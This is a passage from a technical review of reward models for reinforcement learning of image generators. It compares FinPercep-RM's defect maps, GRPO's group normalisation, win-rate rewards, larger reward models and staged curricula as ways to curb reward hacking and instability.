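The three algorithms gave fairly similar results. Before training, DiT4SR scored 0.632 on MANIQA. Training on FinPercep-RM raised this to 0.658 with ReFL, 0.651 with DPO and 0.645 with GRPO. Since DPO and GRPO discard the location of each defect, much of the benefit probably comes from the reward model's better single score rather than from defect locations.

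### Training on swapped regions

The decoder needs examples of images with known defects. Drawing them by hand is slow, so Liu, Fan and colleagues produced them automatically. They collected sharp photographs from the internet, degraded them, and restored them with several existing super-resolution models. Then they cut regions out of each restored image and pasted them into the original at the same place:

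$$I_{\text{mix}} = m \odot I_{\text{restored}} + (1-m) \odot I_{\text{original}}.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the pasted region and 0 outside it. Some masks are rectangles or free-form shapes, and others follow object outlines produced by the segmentation model SAM. The resulting dataset, FGR-30k, contains 30,000 mixed images.

Each mixed image also needs a target map that shows how bad the damage is at each point. It combines two differences between the mixed image and the original. The pixel difference captures changes in colour and brightness. The feature difference compares the two images through DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and responds to changes in structure, texture and meaning:

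$$M_{\text{target}} = \text{Normalize}\big(\alpha\,|I_{\text{mix}} - I_{\text{original}}| + (1-\alpha)(1 - \cos(f_{\text{mix}}, f_{\text{original}}))\big).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. Leaving out the feature difference lowered the trained generator's MUSIQ score on RealLQ250 from 73.5 to 72.1.

Two main losses then train the reward model. The *map loss* is the average absolute difference between the predicted and target maps, so predicting 0.2 where the target is 0.7 costs 0.5 at that point. The *ranking loss* requires the original to score higher than the mixed image, and the mixed image to score higher than the fully restored one:

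$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\, m_1 - (S_{\text{mix}} - S_{\text{restored}})\big) + \max\big(0,\, m_2 - (S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{mix}})\big).$$

The margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the minimum size of each gap. For example, if both are 0.1, a model that is barely sensitive to the pasted defect might score the restored image 0.60, the mixed image 0.78 and the original 0.80. The first gap is 0.18, which exceeds its margin and adds no loss. The second is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.08, and training pushes the scores of the original and the mixed image further apart. Scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 would bring the loss to zero. A third loss keeps the scale of the scores steady as the reward model changes.

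The method gives the exact locations of flaws, and the flaws come from real super-resolution models. But the target map measures difference from the original, which is not quite the same as damage. A restored lawn may have different blades of grass from the real one and still look good. The feature difference should reduce this problem but not remove it. Pasting can also leave seams at the edge of a region, and the decoder may partly learn to find these seams, which the generator's own images do not contain.

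The fixed order in the ranking loss is also a simplification, because people do not always prefer the original photograph. Of the 20,193 image sets that Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues examined, only 1,270 contained an enhanced version that people rated worse than the original, while versions rated better were common. Those enhanced versions were made from sharp originals, not degraded copies, so the ranking in FGR-30k is probably right more often than this comparison suggests.

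### Evidence on reward hacking

Liu, Fan and colleagues showed the problem by training three super-resolution generators (DiffBIR, SeeSR and DiT4SR) with ReFL, using plain CLIP-IQA as the reward. The table shows the generators' scores on DrealSR, a set of real photographs, before and after training. LIQE is another IQA model, and LPIPS measures perceptual distance from the original, so lower is better.

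| Generator | CLIP-IQA (the reward) | MUSIQ | MANIQA | LIQE | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBIR | 0.572 → 0.589 | 65.7 → 64.9 | 0.629 → 0.612 | 3.89 → 3.76 | 0.452 → 0.465 |
| SeeSR | 0.543 → 0.567 | 65.1 → 64.1 | 0.605 → 0.591 | 4.13 → 3.99 | 0.317 → 0.332 |
| DiT4SR | 0.548 → 0.562 | 65.0 → 63.5 | 0.627 → 0.608 | 3.96 → 3.81 | 0.365 → 0.378 |

The reward rose for every generator while every other measure got worse. The same happened on three other sets of photographs, and DiT4SR showed the same pattern with both DPO and GRPO. Training in stages on FinPercep-RM improved all five measures for all three generators on DrealSR.

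The comparison with MANIQA as the reward has less evidence behind it. Liu, Fan and colleagues show a reward curve and sample images with local artifacts and an unnatural, painterly look, but no table of scores. They also show one photograph beside a subtly distorted copy. CLIP-IQA and MANIQA gave both versions similarly high scores, whereas human raters and FinPercep-RM rated the undistorted one clearly higher.

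An experiment in the supplement to *FinPercep-RM* gives the best evidence that the defect map matters. It compares reward models trained with different losses, using the scores of the resulting generator:

| DiT4SR | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 0.632 |
| Reward trained with ranking loss only | 71.1 | 0.628 |
| Ranking and map losses | 72.8 | 0.651 |
| All three losses | 73.5 | 0.658 |

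When the reward model was trained with the ranking loss alone, the generator ended up slightly worse than it began, even though the reward model was trained on the same 30,000 images. The generator improved only when the reward model was also trained to locate the damage. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, which come from text-to-image work, also did poorly, and all left the generator with a MANIQA score below 0.632.

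MUSIQ, MANIQA, LIQE and CLIP-IQA are the kind of overall score that Liu, Fan and colleagues criticise for missing local defects, so higher values cannot show that local defects have become rarer. MANIQA even did worse than guessing in Hong and colleagues' test. LPIPS improved, and it is more relevant because it compares the result with the original.

Human ratings address the question more directly. Twenty raters each compared 200 pairs of restored images, with the low-resolution input beside them. They judged images from DiT4SR trained on FinPercep-RM more realistic than those from the original DiT4SR 79% of the time, and more faithful to the input 77% of the time. The trained model also beat SeeSR, DiffBIR and DreamClear by similar margins. The study shows that people preferred the results of the whole method, but because none of the competitors had been trained on CLIP-IQA, it doesn't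 show how much of that preference came from using the new reward instead of CLIP-IQA.

Some of the published scores also look odd. Of the 12 average LIQE scores for generators trained on FinPercep-RM, nine take one of four values: 4.234, 4.345, 4.456 and 4.567. Averages for different generators on different photographs are unlikely to agree to three decimal places this often. A mistake in preparing the table could explain this, but the numbers need an independent check. The conference version of *FinPercep-RM* promises public code, which would make that check easier.

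#### Hacks that a defect map can miss

FinPercep-RM looks only at the finished image and never at the low-resolution input. A sharp, natural face that belongs to the wrong person may therefore have an almost empty defect map. Zhao and colleagues treat this as the central problem. They found that reinforcement learning on an already trained super-resolution model tended to raise perceptual scores at the expense of content and structure. Their reward combines the fidelity $F$ to the input's content (from 0 to 1) with quality scores for the input and the output (from 1 to 5):

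$$R = F \cdot Q_{\text{in}} + F^{\,Q_{\text{in}}/7}\,(Q_{\text{out}} - Q_{\text{in}}).$$

If the input scores 2 and the output scores 4, a faithful restoration with $F = 0.9$ receives a reward of about 3.74, while one with $F = 0.5$ receives about 2.64. The second image's reward is more than a quarter lower than the first's, even though it looks just as good. This check and a defect map detect different failures, so a reward could use both.

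FinPercep-RM may also miss new kinds of damage that emerge during training, because its later versions learn from the same FGR-30k images and not from the generator's latest mistakes.

### Evidence on instability

The evidence for instability is mostly a plot of reward curves. With CLIP-IQA or MANIQA as the reward, the curve rises quickly and settles. With the complete FinPercep-RM from the first step, it oscillates. Liu, Fan and colleagues attribute this to small local penalties that keep changing the direction of the update. They also describe the detailed reward as having higher variance, though variance may not be the cause. To address the instability, they start with plain CLIP-IQA and introduce the detailed reward in stages.

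The plot is weak evidence for a general rule. It shows one curve for each reward, and neither the paper nor its supplement reports repeated runs with different random seeds. A single curve can look erratic because of an unlucky start or a learning rate that suits one reward better than another. Liu, Fan and colleagues also do not quantify the oscillation. The curves come from different reward models, so the same change in image quality could move one score much more than another.

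The final results suggest a milder problem than the word "dilemma" implies. Training DiT4SR on the complete reward without stages did not collapse, and it slightly raised the scores on RealLQ250, from 71.8 to 72.0 for MUSIQ and from 0.632 to 0.645 for MANIQA. Training on the smooth, stable CLIP-IQA reward lowered them to 70.5 and 0.615. Training in stages raised them to 73.5 and 0.658, so skipping the stages lost much of the possible improvement.

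*Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward* (Xu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) supports half of the dilemma with results from other restoration tasks, such as brightening dark photographs and removing rain or blur. The score rose steadily when DeQA served as an overall reward, but fluctuated noticeably when the reward was distance from the original photograph. That distance is also a single number and involves no defect map, so a reward can fluctuate even if it doesn't locate defects.

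The two groups disagree about hacking. Xu and colleagues argue that IQA models based on vision-language models can detect unrealistic artifacts, and their generators improved with DeQA as the reward. However, they combined reinforcement learning with ordinary training towards the original photographs, which may have limited hacking. When Hong and colleagues tested DeQA on structural artifacts, it did no better than guessing. The groups may disagree partly because their tasks differ. Poor lighting and blur affect much of a picture, so an overall score reflects them more readily than it reflects one malformed eye.

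### Locating defects in text-to-image generation

Region swapping is hard to apply to text-to-image generation, because there is no original photograph to compare with the generated image. In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead had 112 people draw boxes around defects in 30,096 generated images. They trained a vision-language model to predict the boxes and rate each defect's importance from 1 to 100.

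The human labels were inconsistent. When 16 other people marked the test images again, their agreement with the first set of boxes on artifacts was only 0.278 on a scale from 0 to 1, counting two boxes as a match if they overlapped by at least half. The trained detector reached 0.263, which is close to the human figure but still far from precise. The defects in this dataset occur naturally and have uncertain boundaries, whereas FGR-30k gets exact locations from artificial examples.

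The training method, BoxFlow-GRPO, uses the location of each defect to train the generator by subtracting a penalty from the image's overall reward inside each box. Suppose the overall reward is 0.70, the rewards in the group have a standard deviation of 0.10, and one hand contains an artifact of importance 80. The penalty is $0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.04$, so the reward is 0.66 at the hand and 0.70 elsewhere. The method then compares the eight images in the group separately at each location, so an update can discourage the hand while reinforcing the rest of the picture. This is impossible with a single advantage for the whole image.

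Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev, using a fake-image detector to estimate how real the pictures looked. The detector gave the original generator's images an average 0.211 probability of being real. Training on the overall reward alone lowered this to 0.149, as the images drifted towards illustration and anime. Training on the same reward with the box penalties added raised the probability to 0.228. PickScore, DeQA and two other measures also improved slightly.

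DenseFlow-GRPO, an earlier method, uses a heatmap of defects but still lowered the realism score to 0.199. In its public code, the heatmap only weakens the update where it marks defects. If the heatmap value is 0.9 over a bad hand, the hand receives a tenth of the normal update, even when the hand caused the image's low score.

These results support the idea that locating defects can reduce hacking outside super-resolution. They also suggest that a detailed reward need not destabilize training, since BoxFlow-GRPO applied its penalties without a staged schedule and improved every measure after 500 steps. But the run was short, and the penalties were small relative to the overall reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried three penalty strengths, and only the one they chose improved all five measures.

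## Is variation in the reward a cause of instability or a protection against hacking?

BoxFlow-GRPO used a detailed reward without destabilizing training, so detail alone does not explain the instability of FinPercep-RM. Liu and colleagues, who built FinPercep-RM, attribute the instability to the reward's high variance. By contrast, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that closely packed scores drive a generator into reward hacking. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) similarly takes a wide spread of rewards late in training as evidence that the generator is not hacking its reward model.

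These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the papers use "variance" in different senses. In Pref-GRPO, it is the spread of scores among images generated from one prompt at one training step. RewardDance measures the spread of rewards over 1,000 training iterations, which covers many prompts. FinPercep-RM neither defines the spread nor gives figures for it. The training methods also differ, because Pref-GRPO uses GRPO, which divides by the spread of each group's scores, while RewardDance and the main FinPercep-RM experiments use ReFL, which does not.

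### How GRPO enlarges small gaps

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so nearly tied scores can produce the same advantages as widely spread ones. Scores of 0.2810, 0.2812, 0.2814 and 0.2816 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which are spread 1,000 times as widely. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two groups of CLIPScores, one spanning 0.03 and the other 0.003.

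A nearly tied group thus has as much influence on training as a group with clear winners and losers. Wang and colleagues call the inflated values in a nearly tied group an *illusory advantage*. If we ignore clipping and the KL penalty, the group's whole gradient is multiplied by $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Halving the standard deviation therefore doubles the effect of a given difference in reward.

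This matters when the scores contain errors. Suppose an error adds 0.0005 to the lowest score in each group. In the nearly tied group, that score rises from 0.2810 to 0.2815 and the image's advantage rises from −1.34 to 0.51, so training now reinforces the worst image. In the other group, the same error raises the lowest score from 0.1 to 0.1005, and the image's advantage stays at −1.34.

A narrow range of scores, such as that of HPS-v2.1, is not a problem in itself. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would widen the range, but it would also multiply the errors and leave the advantages unchanged. A gap of 0.0002 between two scores is trivial only if the reward model's typical error is about that large or larger.

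*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, contains a proof about noisy rewards that fits this picture. With $K$ outputs per prompt, the average squared error in a prompt's GRPO update cannot fall below a minimum proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K \cdot \text{RV}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise and RV is the variance of the reward for that prompt. Halving the reward variance doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of outputs halves it. If there is no noise, the minimum is zero, so the proof gives no reason to fear low variance on its own.

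### Random and systematic error

Wang and colleagues attribute both unstable training and reward hacking to the illusory advantage. Separating two kinds of scoring error shows when to expect each problem. None of these papers draws the distinction in this form, so the argument is an inference from the GRPO formula.

The score of image $i$ can be written as

$$r_i = q_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the image's true quality, $b_i$ is systematic error and $e_i$ is random error. Systematic error follows some feature of the image, such as a bonus for vivid colours. Random error has no consistent relation to anything the generator can control.

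If the three parts of the score are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. GRPO always rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, so each part's influence depends on its share of that variance. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.0002. Error then makes up 80% of the variance if true quality has a standard deviation of 0.0001 within the group, but only about a millionth if that standard deviation is 0.2.

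Random error pushes the generator in a different direction in each group. Averaging over 100 groups cuts its effect about tenfold, but small batches make the updates erratic. Systematic error pushes the same way every time, so averaging doesn't remove it. If vivid colours always earn an extra 0.0005, training will keep reinforcing the more vivid image in groups where the scores are nearly tied. The reward curve can then rise smoothly while the pictures become oversaturated.

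High variance is just as ambiguous. A detailed reward may spread its scores widely because it detects real defects, or because its defect map changes unpredictably between similar images. A reward that measured only colour saturation could also spread its scores widely, and a generator could easily exploit it. We cannot tell these cases apart from the oscillating FinPercep-RM curve alone. One check would be to score slightly shifted or recompressed copies of the same image, since large differences between their scores would point to error in the reward.

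Errors that start out random can also become exploitable during training. A fixed reward network gives the same image the same score every time, so its errors are random only as long as the generator hasn't found a pattern in them. With more training it can find one, as when a super-resolution network learned to cover its images with patterns that raised their MUSIQ scores.

*CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to testing this question. It studies rewards that a generator calculates from its own images, with no outside reward model. One existing reward of this kind, self-confidence, adds fresh noise to a finished image and measures how accurately the generator can predict that noise. The idea is that if the generator predicts the noise accurately, the image probably follows the prompt.

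On GenEval prompts, self-confidence tended to be higher for simpler images. Within each group, its correlation with compressed file size, a measure of image complexity, was −0.75. Self-confidence ranked the correct image above the incorrect one in only 48% of pairs, about the same as guessing, and its errors consistently favoured plain images. When Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward, its GenEval score fell from 0.687 to 0.474, and the average file size of its images fell from 334 to 213 KiB.

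Their alternative, CANDOR, compares the prediction error without the prompt to the error with it:

$$D = \log \text{MSE}(\varnothing) - \log \text{MSE}(c).$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $c$ is the prompt and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. For example, a simple image might have errors of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.16 with it, while a complex one has errors of 0.40 and 0.32. Both receive a reward of about 0.22, because the prompt reduces the error by 20% in both cases.

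CANDOR still ranked only 60% of GenEval pairs and 63% of text-rendering pairs correctly. But its correlation with complexity was low, at 0.12 on GenEval. Training on it raised the GenEval score from 0.687 to 0.706 and the text-rendering score from 0.626 to 0.704. Evidently, scores could improve despite frequent errors when those errors didn't all favour the same easy change.

The comparison is inconclusive. Lee and colleagues report training with one random seed. The public version of SOLACE, the earlier method that introduced the self-confidence reward, did far less damage, scoring 0.692 on GenEval. The collapse may therefore depend on training details as well as the reward.

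### When the optimiser does not rescale each group

The argument changes if the optimiser doesn't divide each group by its own standard deviation. According to Lee and colleagues, the public Flow-GRPO code subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the two example groups formed one batch, that standard deviation would be about 0.169. The nearly tied group would then hardly affect the update, because its advantages would be only ±0.0018 and ±0.0006, compared with ±1.78 and ±0.59 for the other group.

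Dividing by the batch's standard deviation protects training only when some groups have a wider spread of scores than others. If the reward model gives similar scores on every prompt, the batch's standard deviation may be small too. Wang and colleagues use the group formula to explain why their Flow-GRPO baselines failed, but that explanation fully applies only if their training code divided by the group's standard deviation.

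Sun and colleagues first consider removing the division, which leaves $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$. The advantages in the nearly tied group are then 1,000 times smaller than those in the other group. But the size of the update now depends on the reward's units, so a reward on a scale of 0 to 100 would produce updates 100 times as large as the same reward on a scale of 0 to 1. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) gives one reason why normalisation helps training, which is that it makes different rewards comparable.

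Sun and colleagues therefore divide by the batch's standard deviation. They also raise the size of each gap to a power greater than one:

$$A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}.$$

Here $\Delta r_i$ is the distance of an image's reward from its group's mean. With $\gamma = 1$, an image 0.3 above the mean has nine times the advantage of one 0.1 above it, compared with three times under plain subtraction.

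Sun and colleagues compared this method with DanceGRPO, using the same rewards and training settings. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 the difference was small, with GenEval scores of 0.53 for the new method and 0.51 for DanceGRPO. On FLUX.1-dev the scores were 0.67 and 0.54, and they attribute DanceGRPO's low score to reward hacking. The comparison supports giving nearly tied groups less weight, although the method changes both the normalisation and the weighting of large gaps. The method also assumes that large gaps are more trustworthy, but a systematic error big enough to create a large gap would get the same boost.

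ReFL does not use groups, so the illusory advantage cannot explain the hacking or the oscillation in the main FinPercep-RM experiments. With plain CLIP-IQA as the reward, the MANIQA score of DiT4SR fell from 0.632 to 0.615 with ReFL, 0.608 with DPO and 0.602 with GRPO. Group scaling may have made the damage somewhat worse, but the generator exploited the same reward without it.

### Win rates in place of scores

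Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on several rewards. With HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images collapsed at about step 160 and became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were closer together, which is consistent with the illusory advantage, but the two reward models differ in too many other ways to establish that this caused the faster collapse.

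Their own method, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think looks at two images from the same group and picks the better one. After it has compared every pair, the reward for each image is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the model ranks image $x_i$ above $x_j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an image that wins five of its seven comparisons has a reward of about 0.71.

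Wang and colleagues say win rates help by spreading the rewards out between 0 and 1. But Pref-GRPO still divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If a consistent judge compared the four images that scored between 0.2810 and 0.2816, their win rates would be 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The advantages would again be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the wider spread doesn't change the advantages in this case.

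Any benefit of win rates must therefore have another source. Win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score within a group. If the top image scored 0.2840 and the others 0.2810, 0.2811 and 0.2812, its advantage would be 1.73 with scores and 1.34 with win rates. A model that compares two images may also make fewer mistakes than one that scores each image alone.

An experiment in *Pref-GRPO* helps separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues converted the ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates and trained on those. They also tested Pref-GRPO with 10% of the comparisons reversed at random. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, checks whether images meet specific requirements in the prompt.

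| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| UnifiedReward scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |
| Pref-GRPO, 10% of comparisons reversed | 67.92 | 70.12 | 22.90 |

Converting the scores into win rates visibly reduced the dark style, and Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key to stable training. On the benchmarks, however, most of the improvement appeared only when UnifiedReward-Think judged the comparisons. Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, and converting the same scores into win rates accounts for only 0.70 of them. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for 0.85 of 3.25 points.

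The largest gains on UniGenBench were in logical reasoning, which rose from 32.05 with UnifiedReward scores to 44.09 with Pref-GRPO, and text rendering, which rose from 34.44 to 47.13. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the images. In a separate check on 400 requirements, it agreed with the majority of five people 83% of the time.

Pref-GRPO also had the best result on all four measures of image quality, but this is weaker evidence that it avoids hacking, because the HPSv2-trained model improved on all four as well despite its severe oversaturation. The small drop in the test with reversed comparisons suggests that Pref-GRPO can cope with an inconsistent judge, since random reversals resemble random error. The test doesn't show what happens when the judge always prefers the same style.

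Comparing every pair of images takes more computation than scoring each image because a group of $G$ images contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs. In the timing tests, each training step covered four groups. With eight images per group, switching from scores to comparisons raised the requests to the reward model from 32 to 112 per step and the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds. With 16 images, the requests rose from 64 to 480 and the time from 5 to 22 seconds. These times depend on four separate GPUs that handled the requests in parallel.

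### Larger reward models and late variance

Wu and colleagues built RewardDance on vision-language models with between 1 billion and 26 billion parameters. The model sees a reference image, a new image, the prompt and written criteria, and answers whether the new image is better. The reward is the probability that it assigns to "yes":

$$r = P(\text{yes} \mid x_1, x_2, y, i).$$

Here $x_1$ is the reference image, $x_2$ is the new image, $y$ is the prompt and $i$ is the instruction. The original generator makes several images for each prompt, and RewardDance picks the best as references. Using the best two of 16 images led to a final score of 83.6, compared with 80.6 for the worst two.

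People produced that final score by checking whether the generated images showed the key elements of 240 prompts. The table shows how the score changed with the size of the reward model, along with each reward model's accuracy on human preferences from public datasets.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | FLUX.1-dev score | Seedream 3.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
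| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models clearly helped Seedream, ByteDance's own generator, but they helped FLUX.1-dev less, and most of its gain came with the two smallest models. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy on these public datasets predicts the result of training better than accuracy on data like the reward model's own training data. It is still only a rough predictor, since the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reward models had almost the same accuracy, but the Seedream scores they produced differed by 2.1 points.

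During training, the rewards from the small models settled into a narrow range, while those from the 26-billion-parameter model continued to vary widely. Wu and colleagues interpret the continued variation as resistance to hacking, but they make a more modest claim when explaining the measurement. They say high variance shows that the generator still produces diverse images across prompts and has not collapsed.

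Even diversity is hard to infer from this measurement. Rewards collected over 1,000 iterations vary partly because some prompts are harder than others. A generator that always made the same picture for a given prompt could still have widely varying rewards if it did better on some prompts than on others. A generator that satisfied every prompt perfectly would have almost no variance in its rewards, even if its pictures were diverse.

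Because the reward is the probability of "yes", it approaches 1 and can hardly vary once new images almost always beat their references. The training signal weakens too, because the slope of a probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The narrow range seen with small reward models could therefore mean that the generator had hacked them, or that it had met an easier standard and stopped learning. Wu and colleagues also compared the variance of RewardDance with that of a reward model that outputs an ordinary score, but the two scales may differ, so the raw variances are not directly comparable.

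The human scores are better evidence about reward hacking than the variance is. They show that larger reward models led to images that matched their prompts more closely, which would be unlikely if the generators had mainly learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes. But the raters checked only whether key elements were present, so they could have passed images with oversaturated colours or a repetitive style. A stronger test would be to generate several images for each of a fixed set of prompts, early and late in training, and have people judge both their quality and their variety.

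### Does better visual reasoning help?

Wu and colleagues also improved the reward model by training it on written explanations of each judgement, produced by a stronger vision-language model, which raised the Seedream score from 81.6 to 83.6. During generator training, RewardDance gives its answer before any explanation, so the benefit must come from what it learned from the explanations during its own training.

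In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more basic kind of reasoning. They gave reward models one image with two captions, one correct and one wrong, and checked which caption scored higher. Because the image is the same for both captions, its style and beauty cannot affect the answer. The tests covered counting, positions, and combinations of objects and attributes.

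ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 did little better than guessing on several of the tests, with accuracy between 50% and 52% on one test of positions. HPSv3, a newer model with about 7 billion parameters, reached 86% on that test, but the vision-language model it came from had reached 97% before any training on human preferences. Preference training raised accuracy at predicting what people like from 56.6% to 66.8%, but lowered average accuracy across all the tests, which measure how well a model checks what is in the picture, from 89.4% to 76.5%.

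Su and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data. In an ordinary preference pair, two images for the same prompt can differ in beauty, style and correctness at once. A reward model can often predict the preferred image from its style alone, which gives it a systematic error that a generator can exploit. In their examples, a generator trained with HPSv3 as the reward produced photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces even when the prompt asked for a flat vector logo.

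One possible fix, similar to RewardDance, is to train the vision-language model's own probability of answering "yes" instead of adding a new output for the score. When Su and colleagues did this, the model kept much more of its visual reasoning, but its accuracy on human preferences fell by about 2 percentage points.

They had more success with extra data, which they call CrossPairs. Each example pairs one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". They added about 37,000 of these to 120,000 ordinary preference pairs and trained a model with 2 billion parameters. The extra data raised its visual reasoning accuracy from 78.4% to 85.3% and left its accuracy on human preferences at 66.3%.

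When the improved reward model picked the best of 50 images from FLUX.1-Schnell, 78.1% of its picks were correct on GenEval, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. Su and colleagues also used it for reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA, with ordinary user prompts. GenEval results were on average 5.5% better than with the other reward models, including the much larger HPSv3.

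This is consistent with the finding that larger reward models help. Wu and colleagues compared reward models of different sizes within one design, while Su and colleagues showed that better data can outweigh a difference in size. But GenEval mainly tests whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement, so the comparison provides little evidence about oversaturation or loss of variety. The reported reinforcement learning results for Stable Diffusion cover only 50 iterations, whereas visible collapse with HPSv2 took about 160 steps in the Pref-GRPO experiments.

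Longer written reasoning did not guarantee better scores. UnifiedReward-Think, the judge in Pref-GRPO, writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Su and colleagues used it to rate single images, it matched human preferences only 53.6% of the time and averaged 69.6% on visual reasoning, below the simpler UnifiedReward on both. Its developers had trained it only to compare two images, which is how Pref-GRPO uses it.

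## Can training start with a simple reward and move to a detailed one?

Generators learned to exploit plain CLIP-IQA, while the full FinPercep-RM made training erratic. Liu and colleagues therefore use the two rewards in sequence, a method they call *co-evolutionary curriculum learning*. A curriculum orders training from easy to hard, and "co-evolutionary" means that the reward model grows while the generator trains.

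### How the reward model grows

The method uses a series of reward models, $RM_0$ to $RM_N$:

1. $RM_0$ is an ordinary pretrained CLIP-IQA model. The generator trains on its overall score alone.
2. For $RM_1$, Liu and colleagues attach a small decoder and train it on FGR-30k, their set of photographs with pasted-in defects. The model now produces a rough defect map, which affects its score. The generator switches to this new score and continues from its current weights.
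3. For each later version, they enlarge the decoder and the adapters (small trainable modules inside the encoder) and train on FGR-30k again. The generator then moves to the new version.
4. $RM_N$ is the complete FinPercep-RM, and the generator finishes its training on it.

The paper adds parameters gradually because a sudden jump in the reward model's capacity might itself destabilise training. It gives no value for $N$ and no rule for when to switch, so nobody could reproduce the schedule from the paper alone.

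### The anchor loss

Each new version of the reward model could score images on a different scale. The ranking loss doesn't prevent this, because it only sets the order of the scores and the minimum gaps between them. Liu and colleagues add an *anchor loss*, which compares the new model's score for each original photograph with the score from the unmodified CLIP-IQA:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|S(I_{\text{original}}) - S_{\text{CLIP-IQA}}(I_{\text{original}})\big|.$$

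Suppose CLIP-IQA gives an original photograph 0.80 and both margins are 0.1. All three of these reward models satisfy the ranking loss:

| Reward model | Restored | Mixed | Original | Ranking loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scale | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted down | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Stretched | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

If training moved from the first model to the second while the generator improved from the "restored" level to the "mixed" level, the reward would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. To a developer watching the curve, this would look like a collapse even though the generator had improved. The anchor loss penalises the shifted model and pulls its scores back up.

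A uniform shift in the scores should do little harm to the updates, because ReFL uses the reward's gradient, GRPO subtracts the group mean, and DPO uses only the order of two images. Stretching the scores matters more for ReFL. The gap between a restored image and the original is three times as large in the last row as in the first, so gradients could be about three times as large too. The anchor loss does not prevent this, since the original still scores 0.80. It keeps the scores of clean images comparable between stages but does not constrain the scores of damaged ones.

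### What the curriculum added

The table shows results for the generator DiT4SR on RealLQ250, the set of real low-quality photographs. For the fourth row, Liu and colleagues used a full-size reward model from the start and gradually raised the weights of its map and ranking losses instead of adding parameters.

| Reward during training | MUSIQ | MANIQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 71.8 | 0.632 |
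| CLIP-IQA throughout | 70.5 | 0.615 |
| Complete FinPercep-RM throughout | 72.0 | 0.645 |
| FinPercep-RM at full size, loss weights raised gradually | 72.8 | 0.648 |
| Full curriculum | 73.5 | 0.658 |

The curriculum helped, but the change of reward model helped at least as much. Replacing CLIP-IQA with the complete FinPercep-RM raised the MUSIQ score by about 1.5 points, and adding the curriculum raised it by about 1.5 more. On MANIQA, the new reward model added 0.030 and the curriculum added 0.013.

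Raising the loss weights gradually achieved more than half of the curriculum's gain on MUSIQ but less than a quarter of its gain on MANIQA. Liu and colleagues conclude that growing the network works better. The difference of 0.6 points on MUSIQ is weak evidence for this because there were no repeated runs.

The comparison also mixes two possible causes. The curriculum changes how both the generator and the reward model train, and a reward model that learns in stages may end up more accurate. To separate the two, one could use the finished $RM_N$ from the curriculum to train a fresh generator from the first step. The paper does not make clear whether Liu and colleagues did this in their run without a curriculum.

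### Does later training undo early hacking?

Liu and colleagues say that CLIP-IQA, the first-stage reward, moves the generator in the right general direction, but in their own experiments a full run on CLIP-IQA made the images worse. Either the first stage ends before the generator starts to exploit the score, or later stages repair the damage.

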